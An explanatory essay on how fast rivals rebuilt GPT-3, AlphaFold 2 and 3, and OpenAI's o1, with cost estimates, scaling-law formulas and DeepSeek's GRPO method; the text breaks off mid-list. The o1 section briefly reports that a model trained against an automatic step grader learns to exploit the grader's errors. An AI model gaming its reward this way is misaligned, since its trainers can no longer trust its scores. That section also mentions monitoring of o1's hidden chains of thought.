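GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and then sold access through an API, which let customers' programs send text to the model and receive its answers. Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI did not release the weights of a smaller version.

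The main evidence on what happened next is Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities. He spent roughly 500 hours on it, mostly between April and August 2022, and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He examined nine models closely, including GPT-3. Most of his figures are informed guesses, given with wide ranges that he thought 90% likely to contain the true value.

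DeepMind had built Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, 7 months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy that roughly equalled GPT-3 on benchmarks, after 23 months and let researchers apply for the weights. In between, companies in the United States, Israel, South Korea and China built models of similar scale, nearly all by varying the published method rather than copying GPT-3 exactly, and none made the weights widely available. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this class came from a company with more than $10 million that specialised in machine learning, or from a partnership with one.

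He estimated what the original and the copy cost:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million (5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta paid about a seventh as much for the final run, mostly because it had newer chips. Its NVIDIA A100s can be up to six times as efficient for this work as the V100s that trained GPT-3. Better public software and know-how also helped.

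The work therefore took much less than 23 months. Meta's project lasted only about 11 weeks, including 33 days of training, and Meta published the paper about four months after finishing the model. It must have started roughly 16 months after GPT-3 appeared, though its engineers may have prepared earlier without recording it. Most of the lag passed before Meta began building the model, and publishing more about GPT-3 would have shortened that wait only if it had persuaded Meta to begin sooner.

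### What slowed followers down and what sped them up

Cottier ranked access to computing power as the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Data and algorithmic insights mattered much less, since data was comparatively cheap and most of the insights were public. He estimated that computing for a typical project cost 16 times as much as salaries (3 to 81) and 31 times as much as collecting the raw data (7 to 97). Salaries understate how scarce the skills were, though. He thought a core team needed at least two years of collective experience with models of a billion parameters or more, including practice at diagnosing problems in large training runs.

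Money could partly replace skill. A developer with about $10 million for computing could afford failed runs and inefficient code, and might manage with four experienced people. A developer with $2 million had to get nearly everything right, which Cottier thought only the top three to seven labs could do.

Cottier ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the factor that sped followers up most, ahead of donated computing and free software for training large models. OpenAI had written the GPT-3 paper to avoid hype, and attention surged only after customers began posting the model's output on Twitter, some time after the paper came out. Keeping the paper secret while selling the product would therefore not have prevented this publicity.

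Donated computing mattered most to groups without much money. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, free use of its chips because it wanted to test them and learn what customers would need. French research agencies gave the BigScience project €3 million worth of supercomputer time, which it used to train BLOOM, an open model of about GPT-3's size.

The free software was largely Megatron, which NVIDIA developed in response to GPT-2. Meta, EleutherAI, BigScience and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all built on it. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of tools, datasets and smaller models makes it easier to rebuild a large model that its owner has never released. Grover's code had similarly helped the Brown students rebuild GPT-2. A leading developer can't stop a cascade by guarding only its own work, because other developers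 publish most of what is needed to rebuild its models.

Once such a model's weights are public, others need far fewer resources to use it. Cottier estimated that running BLOOM for a day would cost about $240 and produce 150 million words, and that one good computer science graduate could set it up within three months.

### What each published item saved

OpenAI published GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as how strongly each batch of text changes the weights. Developers usually find good values by training many small models and looking for a pattern. Cottier guessed that this takes 16% of a project's computing budget. He halved that figure because a follower without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of another published model. That gives the 8% saving mentioned earlier, or about $440,000 for a project like Meta's.

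OpenAI did not publish the training code. Cottier estimates that this delayed EleutherAI's model GPT-NeoX-20B by two months (range one to six months), but delayed Meta, which had more engineers and more experienced ones, by only two weeks (one to six weeks). He thinks the lack of a ready dataset, and of code to clean raw text, delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks (one to ten weeks).

EleutherAI worked on its code from December 2020 until it released the model in February 2022. On these figures, publishing GPT-3's code and data would have shortened the 14-month project by about 3 months. He thought the effect was smaller still for the top developers, and was 90% confident that code published a year or more after a model speeds up their later releases by no more than a month, because they have their own code.

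These numbers are less certain than they look. In the summary of his study, Cottier estimates that using GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI one month, with an interval of zero to three months. In his more detailed discussion of publication decisions, he estimates two weeks, with an interval of zero to six weeks. The intervals overlap, and both estimates are small compared with 14 months, but his best guesses for a single, well-documented project differ by a factor of two.

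### How soon someone else would have built it

To estimate the counterfactual delay, Cottier asked how surprising GPT-3 was when it appeared. He made three estimates of when experts would have expected a model to be trained with that much computing power.

- The average for notable AI models was on course to reach GPT-3's training compute in June 2022, 25 months after the paper.
- Leading models often used about ten times the average. On that basis a model like GPT-3 was due in July 2020, only 2 months after the paper.
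- A researcher who had trained large models remarked that GPT-3 had pushed other labs in this direction about a year, or 12 months, earlier than they would have gone.

He gave the estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

GPT-3 thus arrived about 11 months early. Cottier's explanation is that OpenAI was willing to spend more on computing than anyone else was.

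Cottier estimated that another developer would have needed six months, with an interval of 1 to 18, to either build a model as capable as GPT-3 or discover the scaling laws behind it, the formulas that predict how much a model improves with more computing and data. Google and DeepMind already had the people and chips. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, though GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

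If the same six-month delay applies to DeepMind, it would have finished Gopher in about June 2021 instead of December 2020. The interval for that estimate runs from January 2021 to June 2022, so publication may have saved DeepMind anywhere from almost no time to well over a year. Cottier also could not tell whether the speedup came from the paper, the later hype or inside knowledge of GPT-3. The estimate therefore covers everything that rivals learned about GPT-3, and the effect of publishing the method alone was probably smaller.

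OpenAI waited some months before publishing the GPT-3 paper. Cottier believes that GPT-3 finished training in about October 2019. If testing and writing took three months, the paper came out four months later than it could have. A senior OpenAI employee confirmed in an interview that the lab had delayed it, partly out of concern about advanced AI, but said "it's months, it doesn't really count". The employee also described the wait as nerve-racking, since another lab might have published first. The same calculation puts DeepMind's delay of the Gopher paper at nine months.

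Cottier thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models, though he doesn't estimate by how much. OpenAI's four-month delay was two-thirds of the six months he thinks it could have expected before someone else built a similar model. Gopher's longer delay probably concealed less, because by then it was widely known that models of this size were worth building.

### Chinchilla: a published insight that cut costs by two-thirds

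In 2022 DeepMind published a finding that helped followers more than any list of settings. A developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Training compute is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's scaling laws of 2020 had favoured size: with ten times the computing, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. To demonstrate this, it trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much computing as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times the text, and it performed better.

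DeepMind's formula for the pretraining loss shows where the saving comes from:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / parameters^0.34 + 411 / tokens^0.28

No model can get its loss below 1.69, which represents how unpredictable text is. The other two terms are penalties for having too few parameters and too little text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, has penalties of 0.06 and 0.25, so it was mainly short of text. A model with 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens has penalties of 0.14 and 0.17, also 0.31 in total, but training it takes about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, compared with 3.2 × 10²³ for GPT-3. This comparison is approximate because the formula describes DeepMind's data, not OpenAI's, but it agrees with Cottier's estimate that the new scaling laws made a GPT-3 equivalent about three times cheaper to train.

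Cutting the cost by two-thirds helps a follower far more than the 8% saving from published settings. The smaller model is also cheaper to run, and the finding applies to later models as well as to copies of GPT-3. Anyone could use the finding after reading the paper, though only a developer with plenty of chips could have run the experiments behind it. Cottier accordingly ranks algorithmic insights as potentially the most harmful thing to publish, ahead of data, weights, software tools and code. He suggested that researchers privately ask the top developers to disclose fewer such insights, and guessed that these talks had a 20% chance of preventing one publication a year as important as this one.

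### How well the study has aged

OPT-175B was a weaker copy of GPT-3 than the benchmarks suggested. Readers pointed out that users found it much worse. Cottier agreed in January 2023 that it was very likely significantly less capable overall, and later said he would probably no longer count it as a successful replication. The first openly shared model to match GPT-3 may instead have been GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI presented in August 2022. That would lengthen the lag from just under two years to just over two.

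EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, the other attempt at an explicit copy, is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show whether a volunteer group with enough chips could have matched GPT-3. The group set out to replicate GPT-3 but stopped at 20 billion parameters and about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute. Sid Black, one of the main contributors, told Cottier that chips had become the bottleneck and that the group would probably have succeeded with more of them. After reading a draft in which Cottier doubted this claim, Black put the chance at 40 to 50%.

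Image models offer a rough check on the claim that computing power was the main barrier. One reader asked why much smaller organisations had matched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 so quickly. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion, the best-known open rival, took about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute, on chips up to six times as efficient, so training it could have cost about a thirty-sixth as much. The comparison fits his ranking, though he had not studied whether image models were also easier to design.

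Cottier was 70% confident that the top three developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less about their language models. They have since published less, and OpenAI did not disclose even the size of GPT-4. Cottier was also 65% confident that Google would share fewer of its best models, and Google has not released the weights of its strongest Gemini models.

Cottier also expected some developers to react by sharing more. He gave a 70% chance that for the next five years, until late 2027, at least one developer, possibly Meta, would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately spread its capabilities. Four years later that forecast is holding, although Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI now do this more than Meta does. He thought this source of diffusion would more likely than not shrink substantially after the five years, either because the leaders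 had pulled too far ahead or because the developers who shared had come to think it too dangerous.

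## AlphaFold 2 and 3: rebuilding a system before its paper or code appears

AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 are AI systems from Google DeepMind that predict the three-dimensional shapes of biological molecules. Other groups rebuilt both, and DeepMind had disclosed a different amount each time, so these cases show more clearly than the GPT-3 case how much a paper helps others rebuild a system. An academic group with only an outline of AlphaFold 2 came within about ten points of its accuracy in seven and a half months. A start-up with a detailed paper on AlphaFold 3 but no code matched the original on a standard test in four months.

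A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the order of the amino acids. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

Researchers can measure a prediction's accuracy by comparing each predicted atom's position with the real one. They can also test programs blind through CASP, a contest held every two years that gives entrants proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet made public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median error in the 2020 contest, CASP14, was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entrant's median error was 2.8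 ångströms.

### What outsiders knew after CASP14

DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 at the contest's conference, which opened on 30 November 2020, but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five design choices that DeepMind had described at the conference:

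- The network took in the sequences of related proteins, lined up against each other. Amino acids that change together over the course of evolution are often close together in the folded protein. Earlier programs had reduced these alignments to statistics first.
- It used attention, the mechanism behind the transformer, to relate parts of the chain that are far apart.
- It passed information back and forth between the sequences and a map of the distances between amino acids.
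- It then adjusted the positions of the atoms directly, using a type of network that handles a molecule in the same way whichever direction it faces.
- DeepMind trained all these parts together, so that errors in the final shape corrected every stage.

From this, rivals knew roughly what to build. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), they still lacked the specific architecture, the loss functions (the formulas that score a network's errors during training) and the training innovations.

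Jumper and colleagues' paper supplied all three. For example, the distances between any three amino acids i, j and k must obey a simple rule:

distance(i, j) ≤ distance(i, k) + distance(k, j)

DeepMind designed layers that update what the network has inferred about one pair of amino acids by using the other two pairs in such a triangle. To make up for scarce data, the team also used a trained network to predict shapes for about 350,000 proteins, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on these and real structures. When the researchers removed components one at a time, they found that many of them contributed to the accuracy. A rival who guessed one or two would therefore have gained only part of the benefit.

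### RoseTTAFold, built from the outline

David Baker's group at the University of Washington had come second in CASP14. With no published method to follow, the group tried many ways of combining DeepMind's five ideas. Its first successful network exchanged information between the sequences and the distance map, and did considerably better than the group's contest entry. The researchers then added a third track for three-dimensional coordinates, so that all three kinds of information could influence one another throughout. AlphaFold 2 worked on the coordinates only after finishing with the other two.

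The group published the result, RoseTTAFold, on the same day as DeepMind's paper. A working version had been making blind predictions on a public test since 15 May 2021, less than six months after the conference. AlphaFold 2 had made its contest predictions between May and July 2020, so RoseTTAFold was about ten to twelve months behind DeepMind's working system.

RoseTTAFold was better than every CASP14 entry except AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI read the scores off a chart in the paper and compared them with estimates of training compute:

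| | RoseTTAFold | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average TM-score on CASP14 proteins (similarity to the true shape) | 80.3% | 90.2% |
| Training compute, in operations | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²¹ |

The compute estimates are rough. RoseTTAFold's assumes that 64 chips ran for four weeks at 30% of their top speed.

Baek and colleagues suggested that the remaining gap might come from hardware that limited the size of their models, differences in architecture or loss functions, or DeepMind's heavier use of its network for each prediction. Heavier use is probably not the main reason, because Jumper and colleagues later found that they could stop running the network repeatedly on varied inputs with little or no loss of accuracy, which made it eight times faster. Hardware may have mattered more, since the Washington group was short of memory as well as computing power. But AlphaFold 2 needed only about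 twice the compute, so the design details that DeepMind had not yet disclosed probably account for a good part of the ten-point gap.

Nobody knows how long Baker's group would have taken to close the gap by itself, because DeepMind's paper and code came out the same day. The group was also about the best-prepared follower in the world, and a less experienced one would presumably have got less out of five design choices.

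### OpenFold, built from the paper and code

In July 2021 DeepMind released code for running AlphaFold 2, and outsiders could use its trained weights. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* notes that DeepMind did not release the training code or the data prepared for training. Biologists could predict protein shapes immediately, but researchers who wanted to retrain the system or change its design had to rebuild the missing parts.

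The OpenFold consortium built a trainable version of AlphaFold 2 and described it in a preprint in November 2022, 16 months after DeepMind's paper. Much of the work went into data. The known protein structures are public, but AlphaFold also needs an alignment of related sequences for each protein. According to *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction*, computing enough alignments for large-scale training takes millions of processor hours. OpenFold's developers published about five million of them so that others would not have to repeat the computation.

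In 2023, *OpenProteinSet* reported a retraining run of OpenFold. On 90 protein sections from the next CASP contest, OpenFold scored 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold 2 on 45 of the 90 sections.

OpenFold's rebuild was not quite independent of DeepMind. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 partly on predictions from an earlier version of the network. The OpenFold team found it too expensive to train an earlier version of its own, so it generated these predictions with DeepMind's weights. The run therefore shows that another team could make the published method work, but not that an outsider could have reached the same accuracy with the paper alone.

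### AlphaFold 3: a paper without code

DeepMind and its drug-development sister company, Isomorphic Labs, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) described the system at length and gave pseudocode, a step-by-step description of each algorithm that a programmer can turn into working code. The companies did not release code or weights, but researchers could use the system through a free website for non-commercial work only.

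Chai Discovery, a start-up whose staff had worked at companies including OpenAI and Meta, released Chai-1 on 9 September 2024. The company's *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) describes the model as "the result of a few months of intense work". The company tested it on PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, where a prediction succeeds if it places the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position. Chai-1 succeeded on 77% and AlphaFold 3 on 76%. The two models effectively tied, since the difference is about four molecules and chance alone could shift either score by about four percentage points.

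A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed on 20 November with Boltz-1. Ouyang explains in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* that the team wanted an equivalent of AlphaFold 3 that companies could use too. The team released everything, including the training code and data, under a licence that allows commercial use.

In *Boltz-1*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) started by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from the paper's supplement and then looked for improvements. They changed several steps that seemed odd to them, including one where each layer in part of the network replaced its input instead of adding to it, which can make a deep network hard to train. They remarked that some of the differences might just be reporting mistakes in DeepMind's paper. Ligo Biosciences, which was also rebuilding AlphaFold 3, independently made a similar change to the order of operations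 in a different part of the network. Although the paper was detailed, it was more useful to people who could recognize which steps to change.

The MIT team also borrowed from earlier rebuilds. For most of training, half of Boltz-1's examples came from about 270,000 predicted structures that OpenFold's developers had published. OpenFold's work on AlphaFold 2 therefore made AlphaFold 3 easier to copy, as NVIDIA's Megatron code had done for GPT-3.

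At first the MIT team could compare Boltz-1 only with Chai-1, because DeepMind had not yet answered the team's request for AlphaFold 3's weights. A later version of the paper, *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2025), compared all three models on 541 recent structures and 66 from a CASP contest. AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead on overall accuracy, probably because it had extra training data for RNA and DNA. Differences in how well the models placed proteins and small molecules against each other were within the margin of error. Training AlphaFold 3 took about four times as much computing time as training Boltz-1.

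The rebuilds differed more in whether their predictions were physically possible. Some predictions put atoms too close together or bent chemical bonds too far. AlphaFold 3's top predictions passed a set of checks for such errors 58% of the time, compared with 43% for Boltz-1 and 27% for Chai-1. The MIT team then added a method to Boltz-1 that steers each prediction away from impossible shapes, and its pass rate rose to 97% with similar accuracy. Boltz-1 was already roughly level with AlphaFold 3 on the main tests, and it was now ahead on physical plausibility, a weakness DeepMind had acknowledged in its paper.

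The Chinese company ByteDance built another version, Protenix. SBGrid's *Protenix* dates the technical report to 2025. An updated model followed in early 2026. According to The Daily Pac's *ByteDance Releases Protenix-v1* (2026), the updated model performs at AlphaFold 3's level with comparable training data, model size and computing per prediction, and ByteDance released its code and weights for academic and commercial use.

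DeepMind released its own code in November 2024, six months after the paper, and announced the release in an *Addendum* in *Nature*. Academics could run the model but not train it, and they had to apply for the weights. Companies couldn't use it commercially. By then Chai-1 had been out for two months, and the MIT team had built Boltz-1 from the paper. Holding back the code therefore gave DeepMind and Isomorphic at most a few months in which drug companies had no comparable model.

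Outside developers have gone beyond AlphaFold 3. *Boltz-2*, for example, also predicts how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, which helps chemists judge whether the molecule might work as a drug. But it is unclear whether anyone had matched Isomorphic's later systems by late 2026. Isomorphic has kept them private, so outsiders can't check independently by running them on proteins of their own choosing.

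### What the outline, the paper and the code were each worth

| Rebuild | What its developers had | Time after the announcement or paper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | News and a five-point outline | 7.5 months | About 10 points behind |
| OpenFold | Paper, code for running the model, weights | 16 months or less | Level |
| Chai-1 | Paper with pseudocode | 4 months | Level on PoseBusters |
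| Boltz-1 | Paper with pseudocode | 6 months | Roughly level |

All of these groups knew more than the fact that the system worked. Baker's researchers had a rough idea of how AlphaFold 2 worked, so their result probably overstates what they could have done with only an announcement. It still suggests that a strong group can come close to matching a system from an outline of its method. A leader that wants to hide its method would have to be careful at conferences as well as in journals.

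There is better evidence for the value of the paper. While DeepMind was developing AlphaFold 3, Baker's leading academic group was building RoseTTAFold All-Atom for a similar purpose, without DeepMind's method. Abramson and colleagues found it far less accurate than AlphaFold 3 at placing small molecules. Within four months of the method's publication, a new company, Chai, had matched AlphaFold 3. Chai may have had more computing power than Baker's group, so the paper may not explain the whole difference, but it is hard to see how Chai could have moved so fast without it.

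AlphaFold 3's code seems to have mattered much less to developers this capable, since they matched the system before they could have made much use of the code. Biologists who only wanted to run AlphaFold 2 gained far more from its code and weights, which let them use the system without rebuilding it.

OpenFold took the longest although its developers had the most to work from, probably in part because there was less hurry. Anyone could already run AlphaFold 2, so a copy was useful mainly to people who wanted to retrain or modify it. Companies that wanted to use AlphaFold 3 could not, which gave start-ups and their investors a reason to build a substitute quickly. The later teams also had OpenFold's data and several more years of experience with such models. OpenFold's 16 months is therefore not a measure of how long it takes to turn a paper into a working system.

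### How far this applies to language models

AlphaFold 2 was cheap to train. Training RoseTTAFold took about 43,000 chip-hours on 64 chips, which would cost $86,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Compared with AlphaFold 2, GPT-3 took about 100 times as much compute, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, takes about 30,000 times as much.

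Money was a constraint even for the protein groups. OpenFold relied on DeepMind's weights, and the MIT team tested its design changes only on smaller models. The team also thought that Boltz-1 might sometimes place whole chains on top of one another because it was trained on small pieces of large molecules. These problems would be much worse at the scale of a leading language model.

A follower also still has to run experiments after reading a paper. Epoch AI points out that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, although they can learn from the leaders' work. Even a company that understood a rival's method the day it appeared might need three months to train a new model, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods could make up for having only a tenth of the compute.

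Data was also unusually easy to obtain in this field, because every group could download the same public collection of protein structures. Language-model developers, by contrast, pay for much of their best training data and keep it private. For these reasons the AlphaFold cases are a better guide to what Google could do with a paper from OpenAI than to what a university could. A rival with enough chips and data might well match a published language-model method in months, as Chai did with AlphaFold 3. Several companies followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models of their own within months, even though OpenAI had kept its method secret.

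## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1: a hidden method, then a published one

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and kept its method secret. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper on how it was trained. R1 did about as well as o1 on most tests. A few well-equipped companies built reasoning models after seeing little more than o1's results, but university groups and smaller organisations mostly began after DeepSeek published its method.

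### How a reasoning model learns

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, while an ordinary language model starts on its answer at once. In the chain of thought, the reasoning model tries approaches, checks steps and corrects mistakes. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it examples to imitate.

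The training needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a numerical answer or a programming task with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Attempts in which it happens to check its work succeed more often, so it gradually checks its work more.

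DeepSeek tested the purest form of this on R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that received no worked examples. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues report that R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. The engineers helped with some of this, as the score jumped at step 8,200, when they doubled the maximum answer length.

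### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave test scores, two charts and a general description of the method. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time. The charts showed accuracy rising steadily as OpenAI multiplied the computing power used for training or for thinking about each question, but they omitted the amounts of computing power. OpenAI said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to break problems down, notice its mistakes and change approach.

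OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, training problems, rewards or starting model behind o1. It also hid o1's chains of thought, apart from a few examples, and showed users a summary. For safety, OpenAI wanted to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable, and it did not want to show users such text. It also cited competitive advantage. Rivals could have trained on the chains, and Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* explains that a fairly small set is enough to turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner.

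Rivals still learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked, and that more computing power kept helping. They did not know whether o1 also searched through many partial solutions, as a chess program does, or used a second model to grade each step.

DeepSeek tried both step-by-step grading and search, and gave them up. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step of reasoning or to judge whether one was right, and a model trained against an automatic grader learns to exploit the grader's errors. Search worked poorly because a text can continue in far more ways than a chess game. DeepSeek described these failures in its paper, which spared later groups some expensive experiments.

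### The companies that followed a hint

Five other developers released reasoning models within six months of o1's announcement:

| Model | Developer | Release | Months after o1's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
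| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 |

These models were not equally good, and o1 itself was a moving target. In September OpenAI released only o1-preview, an early version that scored 45% on the AIME. Alibaba's preview scored 50% in DeepSeek's comparison, so it had caught up with o1-preview on that test but not with the full o1. OpenAI released the full model in December, after further improvement. DeepSeek compared R1 with that version:

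| Test | o1, December 2024 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (factual knowledge) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 was level with o1 in competition mathematics and well behind it in factual knowledge. DeepSeek also chose which tests to report. On the 2025 AIME, held after R1's release, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. R1 reached the performance OpenAI had described in September about four months after that announcement, and came close to the December version about one month after its release.

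The release dates may overstate how long the best-equipped companies needed to reproduce o1's method. In a footnote, Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic did so within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The footnote gives no scores, so Anthropic may have had only a small working experiment. The rumour is plausible because the basic method is simple and Anthropic already had the chips and a strong model to start from. If it is true, Anthropic spent most of the 5.4 months between o1's announcement and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release improving the model and preparing a product.

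OpenAI also had o1 before anyone outside knew about it. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* mentions reports that the company had worked on reasoning models since 2023. If, for example, OpenAI finished o1 three months before announcing it and DeepSeek finished R1 two weeks before its own announcement, the lag between completions was 6.8 months, compared with 4.3 months between announcements. That would not mean DeepSeek responded more slowly, since it could not react to a model it had not heard of. It may have had some warning, though, because the press had reported since November 2023 on an OpenAI reasoning project, first called Q* and later Strawberry.

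DeepSeek also had a head start. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published the training algorithm it would use for R1 in a paper on mathematical reasoning. Guo and colleagues also describe an experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model from August 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's tuned version. Their phrase "prior to the launch" of o1 may mean that DeepSeek ran the experiment before September, or only that it chose a model released before then, which could not have learned from o1's outputs. If DeepSeek ran the experiment before September, it was already close to discovering the method independently, and o1's announcement mainly led it to spend more on the idea.

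Part of DeepSeek's four months went into the base model rather than into learning the method. The company built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a general model it released only in December 2024. The reasoning training itself took about 12 days on 512 chips. Even with a complete description of o1 in September, DeepSeek would have had to wait for V3 or start from a weaker model.

### What the two models cost to train

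OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used for o1. Epoch AI's "speculative guesstimate" is 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which assumes that o1 started from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little computation.

The estimate for R1 is much firmer because DeepSeek disclosed the main inputs. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

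6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the reasoning training. That is a tenth of the figure for o1, which is a guess, so the ratio is uncertain.

The reasoning training was a small part of the total computation. In January 2025 Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6 × 10²³ operations. DeepSeek had not stated how many answers the model generated at each training step, so Epoch AI used 65,536, a figure from one of the company's earlier papers, and warned that this was its largest uncertainty. DeepSeek later disclosed that the number was 512. With that number and the 10,400 training steps, Epoch AI's formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ operations, a hundredth of the original estimate. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Epoch AI assumed an average answer of 4,000 tokens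 and answers became longer late in training.

Epoch AI's estimate of the price held up better. It guessed about $1 million for all the work that turned V3 into R1, and DeepSeek later reported $294,000:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The price was off by less than the number of operations was, probably because chips do much of this work inefficiently. They have to generate long answers one token at a time, which leaves a lot of their capacity idle.

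The $294,000 excludes salaries, failed experiments and V3's pretraining, which Epoch AI estimates cost about $5.3 million. The pretraining matters most to a follower, because DeepSeek's method worked only on its larger models. When DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, it saw no meaningful gain on the AIME because their longer answers became repetitive. A company that already owned a strong general model could add reasoning for a small fraction of what that model had cost, which helps explain why so many companies followed o1 so quickly.

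### The recipe DeepSeek published

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then scores each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

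Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. On an easier question, where three of the four answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.58. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

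A lucky answer could still push the weights too far, so GRPO limits each update. It adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

average over the group of min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage) − β × drift

The ratio is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Clipping keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a common choice, the right answer in the example can contribute at most 1.2 × 1.73 ≈ 2.08, however likely it becomes. Drift measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how much drift counts.

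An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate the score the model is likely to get. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of the model's answers to the same question, which saves memory and computing power.

R1-Zero reasoned well but mixed English and Chinese and wrote chains of thought that people found hard to read. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages:

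1. It fine-tuned V3's base model on a few thousand readable chains of thought. Most came from R1-Zero, and people and another model had cleaned them up.
2. It applied GRPO to problems with checkable answers, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
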